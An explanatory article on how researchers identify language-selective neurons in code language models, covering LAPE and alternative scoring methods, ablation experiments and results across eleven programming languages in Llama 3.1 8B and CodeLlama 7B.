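# Language-Selective Neurons in Code Language Models: How They Are Measured and What They Show

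## Neurons, programming languages and the meaning of selectivity

A code language model is a neural network that writes and completes programs. Most such models learn many programming languages at once, using a single set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for all of them. *CodeGeeX* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2023), for example, describes a model that learned 23. Researchers have asked whether single units inside these shared models respond mainly to one language, and so could be called Python neurons or Go neurons. They have found units that appear to do so, but how much this proves depends on what counts as a neuron, how one measures its importance, and what one means by "specialised".

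### What a neuron is

The models in these studies are transformers, which process text as tokens, short pieces such as `return`, `+=` or part of a variable name. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds to it, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Within each layer, attention first moves information between token positions, then a feed-forward block processes each token separately. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) attribute most of the extraction of features from text to the feed-forward block. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for each possible next token.

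Neurons sit in the feed-forward block. In its plain form the block multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, define a neuron as one column of the first matrix together with the nonlinear function that follows it. Meta's Llama models, on which most of this research rests, use a gated form of the block that Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed:

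y = (φ(xW₁) ⊗ xW₃) W₂

Here x is the vector for one token as it enters the block, and y is what the block adds to the residual stream. W₁, W₃ and W₂ are learned weight matrices. In Llama 3.1 8B, x and y have 4,096 entries, W₁ and W₃ have 14,336 columns, and W₂ has 14,336 rows. ⊗ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The function φ is Swish, φ(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). It is close to z when z is large and positive and close to zero when z is very negative, and it dips slightly below zero in between.

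Each neuron has three weight vectors: a column of W₁, a column of W₃ and a row of W₂. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, call them the gate, linear input and output weights. The neuron takes the dot product of the token's vector with the gate weights and with the linear input weights, applies Swish to the first result, and multiplies it by the second. It then scales its output vector by this product and adds it to the residual stream. In one of their schematic examples, the gate represents "the next token is a verb", while the linear input and the output both represent the word *review*. This neuron strengthens an existing prediction of *review*, but only where a verb is expected.

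A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for one token. In a gated block, this could mean either the gate's value alone or the full product. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025) follows Tang and colleagues in using the gate's value, φ(xW₁), and counts a neuron as active when that value exceeds zero. A neuron's firing rate in a language, which papers call activation probability, is the share of that language's tokens on which it is active.

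The convention drops information about the neuron's output. If the gate's sum is 2 and the linear input is −3, Swish gives about 1.76, so the neuron counts as active. But the product is −5.3, so the neuron subtracts its output vector. If the gate's sum is −1 and the linear input is still −3, Swish gives −0.27, so the neuron counts as silent, yet it adds about 0.8 times its output vector. Gerstner and Schütze found real cases in which Swish clearly does not behave like a cut-off at zero. A firing rate therefore measures how often the gate's sum is positive, but not what the neuron writes or how strongly.

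*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers and a feed-forward width of 14,336 for the 8B model, which gives 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 feed-forward neurons. Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, put the same model at roughly 1.5 million neurons, though the percentages in their results imply about 1.37 million. They switch off units in the attention part of the layer as well as in the feed-forward block. They may have counted roughly every output of every weight matrix in the 32 layers, which gives 1,376,256. The difference matters when comparing percentages, because a thousand neurons make up 0.22% of the narrower count and only 0.07% of the wider one.

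### Measuring what a model loses

The main studies use base models, which have learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text and have had no further training to follow instructions or suit human raters. For Llama 3, about 17% of that text was code. Tang et al. and Kargaran et al. both chose base models to avoid the effects of further training.

The loss measures how badly the model predicted a given text. It is the sum, over the text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. It is zero only if the model gave every correct token a probability of 1. The gradient of the loss with respect to a neuron's activation is the rate at which the loss changes with that activation.

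Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 4 predicts about as well, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Shazeer used the logarithm of perplexity to judge his gated blocks. With parameters and computation held equal, the version that Llama uses lowered it from 1.677 to 1.636 on a task of filling in missing text, a drop in perplexity from about 5.3 to 5.1. He credited the improvement to "divine benevolence" and had no other explanation for it.

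Perplexity measures how well a model predicts existing code. To test whether a model can write a program that runs, researchers use pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k generated solutions passes all its tests. Pass@3, for example, allows three tries. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) applied pass@k to HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with automatic tests. Zheng and colleagues rewrote these problems by hand in C++, Java, JavaScript and Go to create HumanEval-X, which lets researchers set the same task in five languages.

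Each problem is worth 0.6 percentage points on this benchmark. Chen and colleagues also warn that scores vary considerably with only k solutions per problem. They instead generated 200 and estimated pass@k from the number that were correct. Yin and colleagues generate three for pass@3, so a shift of a few points in their results could easily be due to chance.

Ablation means switching neurons off, usually by setting their activations to zero, and measuring what changes. It doesn't matter here whether "activation" means the gate's value or the product, because if the gate's value is zero, the product is too, and the neuron contributes nothing. The target language is the one whose neurons are switched off, and any harm to performance on other languages is called off-target damage. A sensible experiment also switches off an equal number of randomly chosen neurons as a control, because removing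 enough neurons from any network will hurt its performance.

### Why programming languages are a hard case

Two natural languages usually differ in most of their words. Two programming languages may not. Kargaran and colleagues note that many languages took structures from older ones, along with keywords such as `if`, `for`, `while` and `return`. Yin and colleagues add operators and variable names to the list of overlaps. A loop that adds up a list of prices shows how far this goes. In Python:

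```python
total = 0
for price in prices:
    total += price
```

In Java:

```java
int total = 0;
for (int price : prices) {
    total += price;
}
```

In C#:

```csharp
int total = 0;
foreach (int price in prices) {
    total += price;
}
```

| Piece of the loop | Python | Java | C# |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total`, `price`, `prices`, `=`, `0`, `+=` | yes | yes | yes |
| `for` as a keyword | yes | yes | no |
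| `in` | yes | no | yes |
| `:` | yes, opens the loop body | yes, does the job of `in` | no |
| `int`, `;`, `( )`, `{ }` | no | yes | yes |
| `foreach` | no | no | yes |

Only `foreach` appears in a single column, and PHP has it too. A counting loop is even less specific to one language. Kargaran and colleagues use `for (int i = 0; i < 10; i++)` as a Java example in their translation prompts, but the line is also valid C# and C++.

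Selectivity, meaning how unevenly a neuron responds across languages, depends on which languages are tested. A neuron that detects `+=` will fire in Java, Python and C#. One that detects the semicolon at the end of a line will look like a Java neuron when Java is compared only with Python, but not when C# is included. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of their own method for natural languages. They also found a milder form of this overlap between Chinese and Japanese, where about a quarter of the neurons they identified were the same, probably because the two scripts share characters.

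Neurons can be language-specific even though programming languages share words, because a model sees each token in context, and the context usually identifies the language. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in Pythia 1B, a small open model, that fires on the word `return` if and only if the surrounding code is Go. Zheng and colleagues made the context more explicit by starting each segment of their training data with a comment naming the language, to help the model tell languages apart. But overlap between languages makes selectivity harder to measure, because a low score may reflect shared vocabulary and a high score may come from a punctuation mark that the comparison languages lack.

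### Three claims in one word

Calling a neuron specialised in Go can mean that it responds mostly to Go, that the model needs it to handle Go, or that it does nothing except handle Go. The literature does not consistently distinguish these claims, which need different evidence. Recording activations is enough to show that a neuron responds mostly to Go. Showing that the model needs the neuron requires an intervention, normally ablation. No finite test can fully establish that the neuron has no other function, because that claim covers every input the model might receive.

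Nor does one claim bring the others with it. A neuron could fire only on Go and be redundant because others do the same job. It could be vital to Go and just as vital to Java. (Some papers call a neuron "exclusive" when a method assigns it to one programming language and no other. That describes the assignment and leaves open what else the neuron does.)

The clearest demonstration that a neuron can prefer a language without the model needing it for that language comes from work on natural languages. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) switched off the neurons in Llama 2 7B that LAPE, a score based on firing rates, had selected for Vietnamese. Accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test rose from 37.2% to 38.3%. They then switched off the same number of neurons, this time chosen by tracing the model's predictions back to the units that contributed to them. Accuracy fell to 22.3%, roughly what guessing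 among four answers would give.

That second set of neurons was clearly necessary for Vietnamese, but it also mattered for other languages. English accuracy fell from 45.8% to 35.2% and Chinese from 34.7% to 28.2%. Le and Li call such neurons "language-selective but non-exclusive". Their method is not reliable for every language. When Chinese was the target, randomly chosen neurons damaged Chinese performance more than the neurons their method selected. The experiment is therefore better evidence against using firing rates to infer which neurons are necessary than it is for any particular alternative.

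How much a model needs a neuron also depends on the model's size. Gurnee and colleagues switched off single neurons that respond to French. This raised the loss on French text by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion parameters and about 524,000 neurons. A single neuron can be very selective and still matter little, which is one reason later studies ablate hundreds or thousands together.

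Gurnee and colleagues thought some of their neurons probably responded to only one thing, but said this was extremely difficult to prove. The French neuron also fired on French names in text that was not French, and many of the code neurons did not fire inside comments. A more troubling case was a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare in the test data to lower the score much.

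### From natural languages to code

Tang and colleagues introduced the term "language-specific neurons" together with LAPE in February 2024. They studied seven natural languages and two families of open models, Llama 2 and BLOOM. When they switched off the neurons for simplified Chinese in the largest Llama 2, it answered Chinese questions in a mix of traditional characters and English, and the average score GPT-4 gave its answers fell from 4.30 to 2.46 out of 10.

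In June 2025, Kargaran and colleagues applied the method to eleven programming languages and English. They wrote that nobody had looked for such neurons in code before. Theirs does seem to be the first systematic search, although Gurnee and colleagues had come across single neurons for programming languages in May 2023 while probing for more than a hundred varied features. In December 2025, Yin and colleagues argued that LAPE works poorly on code and proposed the PLS score, which also takes into account how strongly a neuron affects the loss.

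Research on natural languages has meanwhile begun to draw the distinctions that are hard to avoid with code. Le and Li published their test of need in January 2026, and *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) took up their point in August. In September, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) separated neurons tied to one language from those tied to a group of two or three. In Llama 3.1 8B, 57.6% of the neurons it links to Chinese belong to a group shared with Japanese.

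## Scoring neurons by how often they fire

Most searches for language-specific neurons begin with language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. It needs only recorded activations, so researchers can compute it for every neuron in a large model. Tang and colleagues judged that most existing alternatives needed too much computation to run at that scale.

### How LAPE works

The first step is to run text through the model, one language at a time, and record when each neuron fires. Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language. Later studies made do with far less: Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, used about 30,000 words per language. Each neuron then has a firing rate in each language k:

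pₖ = (tokens of language k on which φ(xW₁) > 0) / (all tokens of language k)

These rates don't sum to one, because a neuron may fire often in every language or hardly at all in any. Dividing each rate by the total over all n languages gives shares that do:

qₖ = pₖ / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

LAPE is the entropy of those shares:

LAPE = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + … + qₙ ln qₙ)

Entropy measures how evenly a neuron's firing is spread across languages. It is zero for a neuron that fires in only one language and reaches its maximum, ln n nats, for a neuron that fires equally often in all n languages. Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.

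That cut is not enough by itself, because the division removes the neuron's overall level of activity. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a neuron that almost never fires can get a low entropy trivially. Tang and colleagues therefore also required a firing rate above a threshold in at least one language. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of all firing rates, pooled over neurons and languages, which was 0.515 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

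A neuron that passes both cuts is labeled with every language in which its rate exceeds the threshold, so two or more languages can share it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes that such shared neurons still count as language-specific. Shared neurons are common. Tang and colleagues found about 23,000 language-specific neurons in the largest Llama 2, but their counts for the seven languages add up to 34,527, an average of 1.5 languages per neuron.

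Both cut-offs are conventions. Rahmanisa and colleagues used them unchanged, while *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement* keeps the lowest 5%. Because the first cut-off is a percentile, the method returns roughly the same number of neurons from any model of a given size, however specialised its neurons are, so the count is not evidence that specialisation exists.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher compares Python, Java, C#, Go and PHP. The table shows the firing rates of five invented neurons and each neuron's entropy, first over all five languages (maximum 1.61 nats) and then without C# (maximum 1.39 nats).

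| Neuron | Python | Java | C# | Go | PHP | Entropy, five languages | Entropy without C# |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Java and C# | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.10 | 0.72 |
| Faint Python | 0.006 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Python-off | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.46 | 1.19 |
| Busy | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.59 | 1.36 |

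For the Python neuron, the rates sum to 0.80, so the shares are 0.75 for Python and 0.0625 for each of the other four languages. Python contributes 0.75 × 0.288 = 0.22 nats and the others contribute 4 × 0.0625 × 2.773 = 0.69, for a total entropy of 0.91. About three quarters of the entropy therefore comes from languages in which the neuron rarely fires. If the rates in those languages fell from 0.05 to 0.01, the entropy would drop to 0.32, whereas raising the Python rate from 0.60 to 0.90 would only lower it to 0.73. A low LAPE score thus depends more on low firing rates in the other languages than on a high rate in the target language.

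The Java and C# neuron scores 1.10 over five languages, which is less selective than the Python neuron. Without C#, it scores 0.72, the same as the Python neuron, and looks specific to Java only because its second language is missing from the comparison.

The label can also depend on the threshold. At 0.515, this neuron is assigned to both Java and C#. Kargaran and colleagues used 0.554 when they applied LAPE to programming languages in Llama 3.1 8B. At that threshold, the neuron's rate of 0.55 on C# would be slightly too low, so it would be labeled exclusive to Java even though it fires almost as often on C#.

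The faint Python neuron shows why the threshold is needed, since its entropy matches that of a neuron a hundred times as active. LAPE would probably miss the neurons in the last two rows. The Python-off neuron distinguishes Python from everything else very well by being inactive on Python, but its entropy is close to the maximum. The busy neuron fires on nearly every Python token and on 60% of tokens elsewhere, and its entropy is even closer to the maximum.

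### What the cut-off at zero discards

Before any of this arithmetic, LAPE reduces each activation to whether the neuron fired, which discards information, including how strongly it fired. A neuron whose gate gives 0.1 on every Java token and 4 on every Python token has a firing rate of 1 in both languages. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports such neurons, with activations that are positive in all seven natural languages tested but markedly stronger in one.

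Counting how often a neuron fires also ignores its negative activations. These can matter, even though Swish never goes below about −0.28. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) selected the neurons whose gate sums had the least bell-shaped distributions, then replaced their negative sums with zero and left the positive ones alone. Doing this to 2% of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B doubled its perplexity. Doing it to 1% sharply reduced the model's ability to tell grammatical English sentences from ungrammatical ones. The effect was much smaller for randomly chosen neurons, so the result applies to an unusual minority. Language-specific neurons are also an unusual minority, and the two groups could overlap.

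*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* provides more direct evidence for language. It found that 63–72% of the neurons tied to English alone had a negative average activation on English text. Overwriting these negative neurons with their average values from other languages switched the model's output from English to the intended language 75% of the time, compared with 15% for positive English neurons and 1% for the English neurons that LAPE selected. For switches into English, the success rate was 71% with negative neurons, 96% with positive neurons and 97% with LAPE's neurons. Negative activations evidently carry information about language that firing rates omit, at least for English.

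The third loss is the second factor of the gated block, the linear input that multiplies the gate's value and can reverse its sign. Applying the same cut-off to the full product doesn't solve this. In the models that *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* examined, the gate is positive about 25% of the time, with substantial differences between languages, but the product is positive about 50% of the time in every language. The shares are therefore nearly equal, and the entropy is close to its maximum for almost every neuron.

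Disabling the selected neurons does less targeted damage when they are chosen by the product instead of the gate's value. The paper measures the rise in loss on the target language divided by the average rise on the others, here called the damage ratio. For LAPE on Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio was 22.8 with selection by the gate's value and 4.5 with selection by the product. The convention of recording only the gate therefore has some justification, since firing rates are informative at the gate and almost uninformative at the product, through which the neuron affects the rest of the model.

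### Other ways to score activations

Tang and colleagues tried a version of LAPE that keeps the strength of firing. Language activation value entropy, or LAVE, replaces the firing rate with the mean activation mₖ in each language:

qₖ = mₖ / (|m₁| + … + |mₙ|), LAVE = −Σ qₖ ln qₖ

This would separate the gate values of 0.1 and 4 in the earlier example. However, a few very large activations can dominate a mean, and a negative mean has no logarithm, so the formula needs adjusting to handle negative activations. LAVE also did worse in practice. Switching off the neurons it selected for one language often harmed performance in another. For example, switching off the Indonesian set harmed performance in Spanish.

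Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, keep firing rates but restore the overall level that normalisation removes:

score = LAPE − λ · max(p₁, …, pₙ)

A low score still means that a neuron is selective. With λ at 0.5, the Python neuron in the table would score 0.61 and its faint counterpart 0.91. Zhang and colleagues then count the languages in which each selected neuron exceeds the threshold. They call a neuron language-specific if it does so in one language, "language-related" if in several, and general if in all of them. On Llama 3.1 8B, the language-specific neurons under this scheme had a damage ratio of 126.0, compared with 22.8 for LAPE. Some of that improvement probably comes from excluding the shared neurons.

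A different proposal moves the cut-off. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, wanted a score that would allow for informative negative activations and would not depend on which languages are compared. They define a neuron's relevance to language k as

rₖ = share of cases in language k in which a > P₉₀(a)

where a is the activation and P₉₀ is its 90th percentile. They rank neurons by this relevance and keep the highest. Taken literally, with the percentile computed for the same neuron in the same language, the formula gives 0.10 for every neuron and cannot rank anything. Their description refers to the "overall activation distribution", which suggests a broader pool. If the pool covers several languages, the score depends on the set again. If it covers all neurons in one language, the score is independent of the set, but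 it then favours neurons that are strongly active in general, including those that serve every language. It is hard to see how a score could measure preference for one language without comparing it to others. The method does pick very different neurons: Mondal and colleagues found its selections largely disjoint from LAPE's.

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, avoid a fixed cut-off altogether. They treat each neuron as a detector for the target language and ask how well it ranks texts. They took 500 texts in each of six languages, averaged the neuron's output over the tokens of each text, and sorted all 3,000 texts by that average. The score is average precision:

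AP = (1/N) Σ (share of target-language texts among those ranked at or above text i)

The sum runs over the N texts in the target language. A neuron scores 1 if all of them rank first. With six languages, a random ranking scores about 0.17, and a ranking with all of them last scores about 0.09. Kojima and colleagues keep the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest, so a neuron like the Python-off one in the table would qualify.

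Including the lowest scorers turned out to be important. With no prompt, Llama 2 7B produced text in the intended language 14.5% of the time, averaged over the six. Fixing the top 1,000 neurons at their typical values for that language raised this only to 15.3%. Fixing the bottom 1,000 gave 20.5%, and fixing both groups gave 35.7%. (Their neurons include units outside the feed-forward block's hidden layer. They count 1,359,872 in this model, against about 352,000 for Tang and colleagues.)

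Average precision still depends on the comparison set. If a neuron's activations rank Java and C# texts above all others but don't separate the two, its score for Java is about 0.5. Without the C# texts, the score would be 1. This penalty for responding to two languages may also explain why Kojima and colleagues found so little overlap between languages. In XGLM 564M, a small multilingual model, no two languages shared more than 93 of their 2,000 neurons, and Chinese and Japanese shared only 27. With LAPE, which penalizes sharing only slightly, the overlap for that pair was about a quarter in Llama 2.

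*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* goes furthest in using the whole range of activations. For each neuron it estimates the distribution fₖ of activation values in each language, then computes the overlap between every pair of languages:

S(k, j) = ∫ min(fₖ(v), fⱼ(v)) dv

The overlap is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they never coincide. The method splits the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between the groups is as small as possible. If that overlap is below a threshold, the method selects the neuron and assigns it to the smaller group. This covers negative activations, differences in activation strength, and neurons that become inactive for one language.

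On Llama 3.1 8B, the overlap method selected 2,972 single-language neurons and LAPE selected 4,587. The test replaced neurons' activations with their averages from other languages. On average, this damaged the target language 4.9 times as much per neuron for the overlap method's selection as for LAPE's. The 989 neurons that both methods chose had a damage ratio of 203, while the 3,598 that only LAPE chose had a ratio of about 5. The replacement shifts the overlap method's neurons a long way, because the method selects neurons whose activations differ widely between languages. But equally large shifts to randomly chosen neurons produced only about 1% of the effect. The method's results depend on which languages are included. Without C#, a neuron shared by Java and C# would be assigned to Java alone.

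### What LAPE found in natural languages

Tang and colleagues tested LAPE by setting the selected neurons to zero and measuring perplexity on one million tokens of Wikipedia per language. In Llama 2, zeroing a language's neurons mainly raised perplexity in that language. A plain cut-off on firing rates, a method based on weight changes during fine-tuning, and LAVE all gave less clear patterns. The LAPE result also held for BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and Phi-2.

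The separation was weaker between related languages. On open-ended questions that GPT-4 marked out of 10, switching off the French neurons in the largest Llama 2 lowered its French score from 4.19 to 2.50, and switching off the Spanish neurons lowered it to 2.57. Switching off random neurons made little difference. Worse perplexity doesn't guarantee worse performance on other tasks. Le and Li found that removing LAPE's neurons from the smallest Llama 2 barely affected its accuracy on multiple-choice tests.

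Tang and colleagues also used the neurons to change the language of the output. The largest Llama 2 answered Indonesian questions in Indonesian only 40% of the time. Raising the Indonesian neurons to their average activation for that language increased this to 99%.

They found most of the neurons at the two ends of the network. The second of the model's 80 layers had about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, and the last four had over 1,000 each. They suggested that early layers convert each language into a shared representation and late layers convert it back into words. They also found only 836 English neurons, against roughly 5,000 to 6,000 for each other language, and proposed that a model trained mostly on English needs fewer neurons dedicated to it. The later work on negative activations offers another explanation, which is that the zero cut-off may cause part of the shortage.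 In Llama 3.1 8B, LAPE selected just 61 English neurons and removing them did no measurable harm, but the overlap method found English neurons whose removal raised the loss by 1.47 nats per token.

In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) applied LAPE to 21 languages in newer models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo 12B and two sizes of Aya Expanse. The cluster in the early layers had largely disappeared. In Llama 3.1, most language-specific neurons were in layers 17 to 28 of 32, peaking at 27 and 28. Gurgurov and colleagues attribute the change to architecture or training data. The models' age alone can't explain it, because Tang and colleagues had already found a concentration in the late layers of BLOOM, a 2022 model.

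Related languages shared many neurons in these models too. Swedish and Danish had 290 in common in Llama 3.1, about three quarters of each language's set. Languages with non-Latin scripts had more neurons and shared fewer of them: 1,492 for Tibetan and 781 for Hindi, compared with 269 for French. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that complex scripts need dedicated neurons, but at least part of the difference could come from the choice of languages, as in the Java and C# example. Of their 21 languages, 14 use the Latin alphabet and only one uses Tibetan script. A neuron that responds to Latin letters will therefore fire in 14 languages and get a high entropy, while one that responds to Tibetan letters will look perfectly selective.

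They also tried to make Llama 3.1 answer simple questions in a language other than the one used to ask. They zeroed the neurons of the question's language and added the average activations of the target language, which worked in 42% of cases with the top 1% of neurons and in 55% with the top 5%. Overwriting activations instead of adding to them worked less often, in 36% and 43% of cases. Results were better for languages common in training data, such as German and Japanese.

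These neurons seem to respond mostly to surface form. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ran LAPE on the same sentences in their native script and in Latin transliteration. If the neurons responded to the language itself, the two selections should have been similar. In Llama 3.2 1B, the neurons common to both usually made up less than 30% of all those selected for either. Hardly any of the neurons selected for transliterated text were also selected for English. Shuffling the words within each sentence changed the selection much less, and for languages with distinctive scripts the overlap with the original selection often stayed above 70%.

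Nearly all programming languages use Latin letters and the same punctuation marks, so code lacks the differences in script that seem to account for much of LAPE's success on natural languages.

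## What firing rates show across eleven programming languages

Kargaran and colleagues tested whether LAPE still works on languages that share a script. They compared C, C++, C#, Go, HTML, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python, Ruby and Rust, along with English. In Llama 3.1 8B, most languages had neurons whose removal hurt performance in that language more than in the others. In CodeLlama 7B, an older Meta model specialised for code, only English clearly had such neurons.

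### The data and the selection

Kargaran and colleagues took the code from CodeParrot's *GitHub Code Dataset*, a collection of 115 million files from public repositories, and the English from Wikipedia. They used at most 50,000 files or articles per language.

CodeParrot inferred each file's language from its extension. It counts `.h` files as C, but C++ programmers use that extension too, so part of the C sample is probably C++. HTML files often contain JavaScript, and PHP files often contain HTML. The files also still contain comments and licence notices. A firing rate "in Java" is therefore measured over everything in `.java` files, including some English.

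The usual 95th-percentile threshold for firing rates came to 0.531 in CodeLlama and 0.554 in Llama 3.1, so a neuron qualifies for a language only if it fires on more than half of that language's tokens. LAPE can therefore find neurons that respond to something present throughout a file, but it misses those that respond only to a particular keyword or construction, such as `return` in Go.

LAPE's usual entropy cut-off selects many more neurons for some languages than for others. To make the languages easier to compare, Kargaran and colleagues selected the average number, about 400 in both models, for each language. They then repeated the experiment with larger sets, up to about 15,000 neurons per language.

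Selecting the same number of neurons for every language can bring in neurons that are not strongly selective. If a language has only 150 strongly selective neurons, the method still selects 400, and the other 250 will be less selective. The problem grows with the size of the set. The threshold is set so that 5% of all firing rates lie above it, so in Llama 3.1 an average of about 23,000 neurons qualify for each language, and a set of 15,000 includes about two thirds of them. CodeLlama has about 352,000 neurons, the same as Llama 2 7B, so only about 17,600 qualify per language, and a set of 15,000 includes 85% of them. At that size, LAPE selects most of the neurons that fire often on a language, whatever else they respond to.

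### Which languages passed the test in Llama 3.1

Kargaran and colleagues set each language's neurons to zero and measured the change in perplexity in all twelve languages. They called a language's neurons effective if perplexity rose more in that language than in the others. The other languages serve as the control, and the paper does not report ablating randomly chosen neurons.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 with 400 neurons per language, which is less than 0.1% of the model's total. The averages are calculated from the paper's individual results.

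| Neurons removed | Rise in own perplexity | Average rise in the other eleven | Largest rise in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 1.00 | 0.04 | Rust, 0.16 |
| PHP | 0.64 | 0.06 | Python, 0.26 |
| English | 0.58 | 0.05 | JavaScript, 0.13 |
| JavaScript | 0.46 | 0.03 | PHP, 0.08 |
| Ruby | 0.46 | 0.05 | Python, 0.27 |
| C | 0.43 | 0.06 | C++, 0.20 |
| Python | 0.40 | 0.05 | Ruby, 0.21 |
| Rust | 0.35 | 0.06 | Go, 0.27 |
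| C++ | 0.23 | 0.08 | C, 0.32 |
| C# | 0.17 | 0.05 | Go, 0.11 |
| HTML | 0.10 | 0.03 | JavaScript, 0.09 |
| Java | 0.07 | 0.04 | JavaScript, 0.09 |

Removing a language's neurons always raised perplexity more for that language than for the others on average. For Go, the increase was more than twenty times the average for the other languages. Kargaran and colleagues describe the effects on other languages as negligible, which is fair for the averages but not for every pair of languages. Removing the Rust neurons raised Go's perplexity about three quarters as much as Rust's. Removing the C++ neurons raised perplexity more for C than for C++, and removing the Java neurons raised it slightly more for JavaScript and C++ than for Java.

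With larger sets, the gap between the target language and the average of the others widened in most cases, but it stayed smaller for C#, Java, C++ and HTML. Kargaran and colleagues suggest that the neurons selected for C# and Java are shared with other languages, since separate measurements showed that the model represents these two much as it represents several others. They conclude that identifying language-specific neurons is "not feasible" for such languages. Although this describes Java better, it seems too strong for C#, because deactivating the C# neurons did more than three times as much damage to C# as to the average of the other languages.

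The file labels may explain part of the weakness for C++ and HTML. If the C sample contains C++ headers, a neuron that responds only to C++ will also appear to respond to C. Removing the HTML neurons hurt JavaScript and PHP almost as much as HTML, as expected if the files mix these languages.

Reporting the damage in perplexity points may also distort the comparison, because the same rise in loss adds more points to a language that starts with a higher perplexity. If the loss rises by 0.1, a perplexity of 2 increases by 0.21, while a perplexity of 4 increases by 0.42. Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues (2025), in *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful*, measured perplexity on 2,254 GitHub files in 14 languages, using 18 models that included Llama 3.1 8B and CodeLlama 7B. Java, Go, C# and PHP tended to have the lowest perplexity, while C and Ruby were among the highest. A low starting point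 could therefore make the damage to Java and C# look smaller than it is. It can't be the main explanation, though, because Go and PHP also start low but had the largest increases of any programming language.

The English result shows how much the choice of comparison languages matters. When English was compared with other natural languages, LAPE found very few English neurons in this model, and disabling them had little effect. When it was compared with programming languages, disabling the English neurons hurt English a good deal and code very little. The English set was larger by design, which probably accounts for some of the damage. But a neuron that responds to prose in any natural language would also look unselective when English is compared with other natural languages and very selective when it is compared with code.

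### Why CodeLlama gave a weaker result

In CodeLlama, removing 400 neurons barely changed perplexity in any programming language. The largest increase was 0.15, for JavaScript, followed by 0.09 for Go and 0.07 for Python. C# and Java showed no increase to two decimal places. Perplexity in English rose by 0.19. The pattern for code was no clearer with larger sets, and removing more than 12,500 neurons sometimes damaged other languages more than the target language. Kargaran and colleagues found a substantial margin between damage to the target and damage to other languages only for English.

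They infer that CodeLlama's programming-language neurons are highly shared, and suggest that its training history may be the reason. According to *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023), Meta started from Llama 2, which had learned from 2 trillion tokens of text, including 80 billion tokens of code, and trained it on another 500 billion tokens, 85% of which were code. Llama 3.1 instead learned from about 15 trillion tokens of general text and code, of which 17% were code, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

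Code made up a similar share of CodeLlama's and Llama 3.1's total training data. CodeLlama was trained on roughly 505 billion tokens of code out of 2.5 trillion, or 20%. But most of its code came at the end of training, and Llama 3.1 was trained on about five times as many code tokens. It also isn't obvious that a late phase of training on code should make neurons more shared, since it rewards a model both for reusing neurons across languages and for telling the languages apart.

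Kargaran and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis and haven't tested it. Their results with 400 neurons don't fit it well. If several languages depended on the same neurons, removing those neurons should have hurt performance in several languages, but in CodeLlama it had almost no effect. Removing the JavaScript set raised perplexity by 0.15 in JavaScript and by no more than 0.01 in any other language. The largest increase that removing any set caused outside its own language was 0.04. These neurons look selective but unimportant, perhaps because other neurons can serve the same function.

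The evidence for sharing comes from the largest sets, and CodeLlama's smaller size may partly explain it. A set of 12,500 neurons includes about 71% of those that qualify for an average language in CodeLlama, compared with 54% in Llama 3.1. Reaching the same number in CodeLlama therefore requires including less selective neurons.

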